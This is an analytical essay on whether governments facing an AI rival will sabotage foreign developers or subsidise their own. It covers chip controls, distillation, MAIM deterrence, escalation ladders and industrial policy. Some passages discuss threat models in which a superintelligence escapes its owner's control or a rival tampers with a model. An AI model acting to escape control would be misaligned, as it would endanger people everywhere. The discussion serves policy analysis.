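# Sabotage or Subsidy: How a Government Might Respond to a Rival Country's AI Developers

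## The choice facing a government with a foreign rival in AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and people who work on AI disagree about how near it is, but the heads of companies in both the United States and China have said they intend to build it. A government that learns a rival country's developers may get there first can try to slow them down, by measures ranging from withholding chips to bombing data centres. It can also try to speed up its own developers with money, electricity and lighter rules, or do some of both.

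Much of the fear is about what might follow AGI. Some officials and researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. They think the first country to have it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 history of the idea, this belief spread through American policy circles after ChatGPT's release in 2022, but several officials in the second Trump administration have rejected the premise that AGI is close. A government that rejects this premise faces something closer to an ordinary commercial contest and has much less reason to consider violence.

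The United States and China are the usual example. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, extends the reasoning to any pair of rival countries and suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading project because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

### What an AI project consists of

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the best current level. It needs compute, which means both specialised chips and the computing work they do. The chips sit in data centres, which need large and steady supplies of electricity. Researchers and engineers write the software, gather the data and start a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation and produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

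Large data centres are probably the easiest part to find, since they occupy big sites and draw heavily on the local grid. The chips inside them are the hardest part to replace, at least for a Chinese developer. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast on AI risk, this is because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines and it is not allowed to sell them to China, and because China cannot make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips require. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, with more difficulty, but prefer Western ones when they can get them because the programming tools for Chinese chips are buggy and poorly documented.

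Chinese companies get much of their compute from outside China. They rent time on American chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster in Norway. An American attack on that hardware would hit a third country, and in Norway's case a NATO ally.

Some evidence suggests that losing rented chips would delay a project for a long time but not end it. People familiar with Moonshot, a Beijing startup, told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas compute, the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to twelve or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The sources are anonymous, and the figure is a company's internal guess.

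Data and weights are far easier to move. In 2025, 80,000 Hours recounts, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, 15 hard drives to a case, and planned to fly home with the finished model. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, so an attack on the building that produced it may not destroy it. An attacker might do more harm by striking during a training run, but developers routinely save partly trained versions. Most leading Chinese developers also release their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and no one can recall.

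A rival can also copy ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. A rival can also learn from a model by distillation, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Anthropic, an American developer, says the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. Skilled people are harder to copy than files, but China has many of them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees there, and a growing share stay.

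### The range of responses

The mildest response is industrial policy, in which a government strengthens chosen domestic industries through grants, cheap power, equity stakes, purchasing or lighter rules. For example, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for faster approval of AI infrastructure, fewer regulatory barriers and more government buying of AI. Such measures don't interfere with the rival's projects, but the rival may still see them as hostile. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, where a Chinese participant complained that its opening talk of a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

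Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States has applied broad ones to China since October 2022. Espionage is more hostile, and it serves either strategy. Stolen designs or weights help a government's own developers catch up, and knowledge of the rival's progress helps the government decide whether and when to take more hostile action. Distillation falls between copying a product and spying. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious campaigns to extract capabilities from American models.

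Sabotage is the deliberate disruption of a rival's AI project by cyber, covert or military means. A covert operation might corrupt a training run or damage a power supply while the attacker denied any involvement. A kinetic attack, such as a drone or missile strike, causes physical destruction and is much harder to deny. Either is a preventive attack if it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage alone would do much to deter rivals, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

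Governments can combine these measures, as proposals in the American debate already do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) groups the recommendations of its November report on Chinese models under headings that include building an American alternative, sharing threat information, imposing costs on illicit extraction and working with allies. No heading covers attacks on Chinese developers. This is weak evidence about Washington's intentions, because a committee would be unlikely to announce a sabotage campaign in public and the report has a classified annex.

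Predicting what a government will do is different from recommending what it should do. A strategist can consider a strike on a foreign data centre reckless and still expect a frightened president to order one. ChinaTalk's December 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow its own developers by regulation and probably keep its lead. A reader could accept every figure in that argument and still predict that Washington won't slow them. The prediction depends on what leaders believe, who influences them and how governments have behaved in comparable cases, whereas the recommendation requires a judgement about which outcomes are worth risking.

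### Where the two countries stood in late 2026

By most estimates, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by somewhat more than half a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. At the start of December, 80,000 Hours estimated the gap at six and a half months.

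All these figures depend on how the gap is measured. Model capabilities advance in jumps as companies release new models, so comparing a trailing model with the nearest American one above or below it will either overstate or understate the gap. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 makes this point in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' results. Release dates also mislead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

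A much smaller estimate of the gap has had more publicity. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, according to The Next Web (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The Stanford figure appears to come from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model there was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by the Chinese model's rating gives 2.7%, but these ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage means very little. On the usual chess-style scale, a 39-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons. Users therefore prefer the American model by a narrow margin, but this is weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest tasks.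 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the leading American model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and the leading Chinese model scored 47.

The gap may now be growing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, and American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Reuters' sources say that Z.ai, another Beijing developer, did not release its next flagship model in November as planned, and that Moonshot's could be delayed until mid-2027. Tom's Hardware suggests that the American lead could reach nine months.

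The gap in compute is far larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, IFP estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The observed lead is only half as long, and IFP attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation. By this arithmetic, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as two more doublings of compute, or four times as many chips. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind that estimate scarce, though its author suspects that the full benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance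 of its Kimi K3 model.

Other compute figures measure different things. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, counting chips produced rather than chips used. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74%.

If followers recover about half of a lead by copying, part of whatever Washington spends on its own developers helps Chinese ones, unless it also stops the copying. Beijing currently has more immediate reason than Washington to fear that a foreign rival will reach AGI first. IAPS assumes this situation, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, whereas most American writing on the subject is about Washington's worries over a Chinese project. Spending alone would also help Beijing less while its companies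 cannot buy enough good chips.

Private companies do most of the AI development in both the United States and China. The American leaders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Chinese leaders include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and according to CAISI its market value had reached $65 billion by July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. But the House Homeland Security Committee describes the release of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. Both accounts can be right, since a state can fund the spread of its companies' products without running a secret AGI programme. In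 that case, a government weighing sabotage would face a choice of commercial firms with customers and shareholders rather than a single military laboratory.

### An old question

In the years after 2010, when security researchers identified Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, were already debating how a government might respond to a foreign AI project. One suggested that the US government could shut down almost any domestic AI project it knew about, and might try a Stuxnet-style attack on a foreign one, though perhaps not against a nuclear power such as China or Russia. Another replied that the US government had not even managed to stop the Chinese military's hacking groups. The first conceded that computer networks might be harder to sabotage than centrifuges, but argued that an AI project might still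 be more fragile than a hacking group because building AI is hard. The same contributor also thought the ease of making backups would be a large problem for a saboteur.

In a second LessWrong discussion, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (October 2012 or later), one participant quoted the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI. They thought it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

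The economist James Miller contributed scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*, written as speeches by an American president. In one, the Chinese programme consists of twenty software engineers, the CIA has little hope of penetrating it, and the president orders his own team to hurry. In another, the programme is big enough for spies to locate, and the president orders an immediate bombing. In a third, the president cannot find the programme and launches a nuclear war. Frontier AI has since turned out to need large data centres, which removes much of the difficulty of finding the target, but backups remain a problem and China still has nuclear weapons.

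## The case that governments will sabotage rival AI projects

The LessWrong contributors and James Miller imagined a president ordering sabotage after discovering a foreign project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which makes the best-known argument for expecting sabotage, treats it as a standing threat between great powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, and that states that understand this will hold back. They introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for this form of deterrence.

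### Why a rival's project could look like a threat to survival

A government might fear a foreign superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. The project's owner might use the AI to dominate every other country, or might lose control of it, in which case the AI itself could endanger people everywhere. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that even the owner's allies would have reason for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

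Promises would do little to reassure rivals. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Oscar Delaney's IAPS essay on deterrence explains that such a promise is hard to believe because once a state has a decisive strategic advantage, other countries can no longer put pressure on it if it breaks its word.

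The United States and China are only months apart in AI, so it isn't obvious how either could gain so large a lead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next. If the leader's research then ran ten times as fast, a seven-month head start would be worth almost six years of progress at the old pace. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, and Delaney himself have questioned whether a lead would grow this way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier developers are planning for such a recursion, and that a state cannot stake its security on the hope that those developers are wrong.

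It is also uncertain whether a superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that it might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Delaney doubts that even a superintelligence could disable a whole arsenal, and thinks dozens of warheads might remain.

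Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree sharply about who is ahead. A government could therefore attack a project that posed no real threat to it.

### Why the threat of disruption might deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a government frightened by a rival's AI project would have the means to stop it, because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most developers is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Defending against all of this would take time and money that the developer could otherwise spend on its models. An attacker might not need to destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China could tamper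 with an American model, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust the model for military work.

If disruption is easier than defence, a state considering a race for dominance must allow for the chance that rivals will stop its project and the money will be wasted. Let V be the value of winning, C the cost of the project and q the probability that rivals stop it. Racing is worthwhile only if (1 − q)V is greater than C. If leaders think winning is worth 20 times what the project costs, racing is a bad bet only when rivals have a better than 95% chance of stopping it.

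Rivals are willing to attack because they think the prize is world dominance, but a leader who agrees will accept long odds to win it. The threat becomes much stronger if an attack also brings wider losses, such as a war. Racing is then worthwhile only if (1 − q)V is greater than C + qK, where q is the chance of being stopped, V is the value of the prize, C is the cost of racing and K is the wider losses. If K is as large as V, a 48% chance of being stopped is enough to deter the leader. A threat to attack only the project may therefore be too weak, and threatening anything worse increases the danger of war.

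### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible actions from mildest to most severe, starting with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for an ordinary technical failure, followed by open cyberattacks on the project and its facilities. Kinetic attacks on data centres are more severe, and the paper presents them as a last resort that states will probably not need. The most severe actions are threats against targets unrelated to AI.

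Delaney's version of the ladder extends to the assassination of researchers and the use of nuclear weapons, although he thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it. He expects China to start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. These would show the United States how seriously China took the matter and leave time for the two governments to negotiate.

The ladder only helps if each side interprets the other's actions correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to explain it to each other in advance, so nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They want states to improve their cyber capabilities, so they need missiles less, and to build large data centres far from cities, so a strike would kill fewer people. They also recommend inspections, which would help a government distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that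 runs consumer chatbots.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This is a lot to ask of a government, because it would have to deliberately leave some of its most valuable companies exposed to foreign attack. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

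### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Both arrangements require each side to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. An AI project that nobody could sabotage would cause a similar problem, since its owner could race without fear of interruption.

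Under MAD, a state threatens to destroy another society in retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the MAIM threat to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say that the parallel with MAD is only a teaching aid. A nuclear power must keep enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike, and must know who attacked it. A state can disable an AI project without meeting either requirement, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

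A threat to stop a project is also more believable. Few leaders would believe that a rival would destroy their country over a training run, but they might well believe that it would try to corrupt the run. But the milder threat gives them less to lose by racing, as the calculation above shows. States might also carry it out often, whereas nuclear deterrence has lasted because no nuclear power has had to carry out its threat.

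### Whether MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, and they also recommend preserving it.

The evidence that MAIM already exists is mostly about capability. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. They assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. Both countries therefore probably have plans for attacking each other's data centres, but plans alone are far from enough to deter either country.

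If deterrence were working, the leading country would be holding back for fear of attack. Instead, the United States has published a plan describing a race for global dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite no case of a state sabotaging a frontier developer in response. They could fairly answer that no country has yet begun the fully autonomous research they regard as most dangerous. Even so, rivals have not made clear what would provoke an attack, and Washington has not settled how it would respond to one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems, calls the lack of a clear American posture for deterring theft and sabotage a significant gap in strategy and recommends committing in advance to penalties such as sanctions. A government that followed this advice would try to deter sabotage, whereas MAIM requires it to accept that rivals may sabotage its projects.

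The more defensible claim is that states could attack each other's AI projects and might if frightened enough. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they describe the default as unstructured preemption, which their proposals would turn into more stable deterrence.

The case for preserving MAIM is that it could delay superintelligence without first requiring a treaty. Its proponents hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Delaney lists what to weigh before agreeing, including how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with more time, and how much it matters whether the United States shares the future with China.

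### Putting odds on the argument

Delaney makes the prediction easier to examine by reducing it to three premises, with China as the potential saboteur.

He estimates a 70% chance or so that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He thinks China's awareness of AI will grow, but that its establishment may find predictions of total dominance hard to take seriously. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60% chance that it will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The strategic logic seems strong to him, although starting such a campaign would be psychologically and institutionally difficult. If both happen, he sees about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

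| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | 0.7 | 70% |
| It also delays American AI by six months or more | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42% |
| The United States also backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises are closely connected. The multiplication therefore does not depend on his statement that he treats the premises as largely independent, which seems to conflict with his point that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

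The connection would matter if he had estimated the last 60% without really imagining that China had already done serious damage. In that case the 60% for an attack and the 60% for an American retreat would be separate estimates, and the chance of both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The final answer would be between 14% and 42%. It would probably fall in the upper part of that range if China attacked mainly when it correctly expected the United States to give way.

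A more serious problem is that Delaney mislabels the 25%. He describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so that chance depends only on the first two premises and should be 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives up the race.

Even 42% leaves out cases in which the threat of sabotage works without an attack. If Washington slowed down because it feared sabotage, and China therefore never attacked, the second premise would be false. China might also attack for other reasons. Delaney mentions that strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. On his own figures, the chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American AI by six months is therefore somewhat above 42%.

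The 25% figure is only as reliable as the three estimates behind it, which Delaney presents as his own judgements. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would reduce the figure to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%.

### The conditions a standoff would need

Sabotage could delay AI development without producing a lasting standoff. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine what such a standoff would require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In the scenario they call Threat of Sabotage, AI advances slowly because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects, and sometimes do. They are unsure whether this scenario is likely or would be stable.

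Their main condition is that countries must be able to detect a dangerous project and stop it faster than its owner can complete it in secret. Barnett and Scher call the time the owner needs the breakout time. If a breakout took six months, for example, a rival that needed four months to notice it and three to organise an attack would be too late. Detection is fairly easy while frontier training requires many thousands of chips. It would become much harder if a developer could make an existing model dangerous with a small amount of extra training.

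Security would also have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the projects and disrupt them. Repeated attacks might make it too strong for further sabotage, since each one gives the victim a reason to repair the weakness that let the attacker in. Barnett and Scher suggest that the number of usable methods could eventually fall to zero. If a first attack delays a project, that is therefore weak evidence that states could keep delaying it for years.

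States could agree to measures that make these conditions easier to meet. They could allow each other to monitor data centres, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed surveillance flights, or lengthen breakout times by dismantling chips and factories. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that these changes would make the scenario begin to resemble the international system they prefer, in which countries work together to build the means to halt AI development. They rate the risk of war as low under that system, but high both under Threat of Sabotage and if the United States races for dominance through a national project. In their assessment, avoiding sabotage would therefore not be enough to remove the risk of war.

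Their historical examples give the argument some support. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War, the United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States used cyber sabotage against North Korea's. Barnett and Scher caution that past sabotage typically occurred in wartime, although the operations against Iran and North Korea took place outside open war.

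All three targets were government weapons programmes, however, and none belonged to a country with anything like China's present ability to retaliate. These cases are weaker evidence of how a government would treat a foreign company that also sells chatbots. As a counterexample, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided not to.

### Sabotage by the country in the lead

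The leading country might also use sabotage to gain time. Nick Marsh sets out such a plan in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. He wrote it as a guest author for the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group has used the plan in its internal discussions, and most of its staff tentatively agree with the piece.

Under the plan known as Plan B, the US government takes AGI seriously but has no strong agreement with China. It coordinates the AGI projects that are willing to cooperate and sabotages those that are not, such as Chinese ones. The government aims for a lead of at least a year, during which it would use AI systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Epoch AI puts the average American lead at about seven months, so the government would need roughly five more. It could gain them by speeding up American projects before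 the pause or by slowing down Chinese ones.

The group neither forecasts Plan B nor considers it the best option. When Marsh wrote, he thought the most likely course was a race between companies with little government involvement. He calls sabotage a "terrible" option because it would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a world war. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead recommends a deal in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the two countries would verify a ban on runaway AI self-improvement.

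Marsh is also unsure whether the United States should prepare to carry out sabotage in case there is no deal. Being able to attack Chinese data centres would make an unrestrained race less attractive to China and might persuade it to negotiate. But it could also make Washington less interested in negotiating, or lead China to strengthen its defences or attack first. A government that acquires the means of sabotage as a bargaining tool could therefore become more likely to use them.

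### The country that cannot win by investing

A country that is far behind has a stronger motive for sabotage than either of the leaders, the United States and China. China can reasonably follow the United States closely instead of attacking. Delaney counts this among the reasons China might not resort to sabotage, since a follower that can copy or steal the leader's advances may never face a decisive gap. The Institute for Progress estimates that copying already closes about half of China's gap with the United States.

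Russia has no such prospect. Extra spending would be unlikely to bring it near the frontier, and stolen model weights would be of limited use without enough compute to run them at scale. If Russia believed that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, disrupting the project might be the only response with much chance of working. It would also have fewer AI data centres to lose if the United States retaliated in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

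Russia's motive for sabotage depends heavily on whether it believes its nuclear arsenal would protect it even from a rival with superintelligence. If so, it can tolerate being far behind in AI. If not, it has more to fear than most countries, because that arsenal is the main reason other great powers cannot coerce it. Even if Russia disabled the leading American project, other American projects and the Chinese ones would remain, so it would have to keep attacking several countries' developers to be safe.

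China's position could come to resemble Russia's. Delaney notes that a shortage of compute might leave China uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. The American rule of November 2026 on chips in foreign data centres makes it harder for China to follow the United States, as do better defences against distillation. If these measures work, Beijing will have less to gain from investment and copying, and sabotage will look better by comparison.

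## The case that governments will support their own companies instead

As far as outsiders can tell, governments that worry about foreign AI developers have mostly responded by helping their own. This evidence is biased, because grants appear in public budgets and covert sabotage does not. Still, the US and Chinese governments have both put billions of dollars into companies they consider strategic, while even Hendrycks and Khoja cite no attack on a frontier developer.

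### Why support is the easier choice

A government can subsidise its own companies under its own laws, through departments that do such work every year. Sabotage abroad breaks the other country's laws, and its advocates have to persuade a few leaders to accept some risk of war. Subsidies are easier to advocate because the companies that stand to gain will help. The economist Paul Krugman's *Is Free Trade Passé?* (1987) points out that such policies bring large gains to small groups while everyone else shares the cost, so the winners know more about the policy and lobby harder. Krugman meant this as a warning against industrial policy, but it is also a reason to expect governments to adopt it often, whether or not it works.

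Support also appeals to politicians who agree on little else. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang noted in The Wire China in 2026 that Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both open to a public fund that would give citizens a share of the wealth from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas. These positions are good evidence of what politicians and companies think but weaker evidence about voters, who might want a share of the profits without wanting to pay for subsidies.

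Sabotage is worth its risks only if the rival's AI would have become dangerous, whereas a power line or a chip factory is useful even if AGI never arrives. Officials can therefore approve the same project whether they expect AGI in two years or think the idea is nonsense. Some support also makes money. The US government paid $8.9 billion for shares in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the shares were later worth as much as $61 billion, before falling to about $41 billion. A gain like this makes the next investment easier to propose, even though one success doesn't show that industrial policy usually makes money.

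A subsidy also gives rivals a poor pretext for war. A rival that objects can impose tariffs, complain to a trade body or subsidise its own companies. It might still see a heavily subsidised AI project as a threat and attack it, but it would have to justify using force in response to another country's domestic spending.

These arguments explain why governments try supporting their own companies first. They are a much weaker guide to what a government would do if it believed that a rival was months from a decisive strategic advantage and that no amount of spending would let it catch up.

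### What support changes for a developer

A grant reduces the cost of building something, and the company doesn't have to repay it. But a grant speeds up the work only if the company was short of money. A company building a chip factory that will earn nothing for years may be, but an AI developer with investors competing to fund it is less likely to be.

When a government buys an equity stake, the company gets cash without having to pay interest. Its existing owners hold a smaller share, and the government gains a claim on profits and sometimes a vote. Lenders may also become more generous because they expect the state to rescue a company it partly owns. Zhang warns that this could create AI companies that are "too big to fail". In 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, caused controversy by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure.

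Help with power and land mainly saves time. Chips are useless until their data centre has electricity, so a developer with chips waiting might gain more from an early grid connection than from a large grant. Government contracts give a developer steady income and a demanding customer, although the government may want a say in how the product works.

Lighter rules cost the treasury almost nothing. They let a developer build and release models sooner, but some of the time saved may come from doing less testing, which could make the models less safe. Public compute, meaning chips that a government provides or pays for, can greatly help a university laboratory. It helps a frontier developer much less, because the developer already has far more compute than a typical public centre could offer.

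### What the United States has done

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion in grants for chip factories and related plants in the United States. The Trump administration has since moved from grants towards ownership. It took a 9.9% stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion. The stake did not come with a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The money came from awards the government had already made to Intel but not yet paid, so the deal changed the terms of Intel's support more than the amount.

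Mint counted 43 deals since January 2025 that gave the government shares or the right to acquire them, at a total cost of about $30 billion. Fourteen were in the chip sector, including $150 million for xLight, which makes lasers used in chipmaking. At least 16 involved metals, minerals and other natural resources, and nine companies were in quantum computing. Many deals combine shares with loans or supply agreements, and analysts call the legal authority for them untested, so a court might find some of this support unlawful.

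By early October 2026, the US government had discussed taking a stake in a frontier AI developer but had not done so. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Trump later told TIME magazine that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, 5% would be worth $70 billion, more than twice the cost of all 43 existing deals. If OpenAI gave the shares away, however, it would be subsidising the government. OpenAI would presumably benefit politically, since a government with a stake that large would want the company to succeed.

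The US government has mostly helped data centres through permits and land. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends exempting some data-centre work from lengthy environmental reviews and building data centres on federal land. That month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for them, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. The plan also recommends that federal agencies consider how strictly a state regulates AI before giving it AI-related money, which puts pressure on states to keep their rules light. None of this has an obvious price, so comparing budgets will understate American support.

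Public compute is the clearest case of companies helping the state. According to a Russian-language report, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI in science. The federal government was expected to contribute $100 million. The programme's computing platform is meant to pool two gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and it serves researchers who would otherwise struggle to get time on good chips.

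### What China and Britain have done

In early 2025 China created a National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion. Zhang explains that the money came from the third phase of the country's semiconductor fund and that both funds aim to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. The AI fund therefore invests in everything from chip design to applications. In March officials also announced a venture fund for advanced technology. Nover reports in *China announces a state-backed AI fund* that local governments and private companies are to provide $138 billion for it over 20 years. That averages about $7 billion a year for several industries.

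Cities and provinces have their own programmes. In *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, Cheng (2026) reported in May that investment funds backed by Beijing and Shanghai had bought into Moonshot. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

The national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek was much smaller than planned. In May 2026, CnTechPost's *China's chip fund in talks to lead DeepSeek funding at $45 billion* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the state semiconductor fund wanted to lead DeepSeek's first round of outside investment. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reported that when the round closed in June, the AI fund had put in about $150 million of the $7.4 billion total. DeepSeek's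 founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about $3 billion, 20 times as much.

The state did get unusually good terms. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reported that only the AI fund kept its voting rights and avoided the lock-up. At a valuation of just over $50 billion, the fund's investment bought about 0.3% of DeepSeek. That is far too little to outvote Liang, but it gives Beijing a formal place among the owners.

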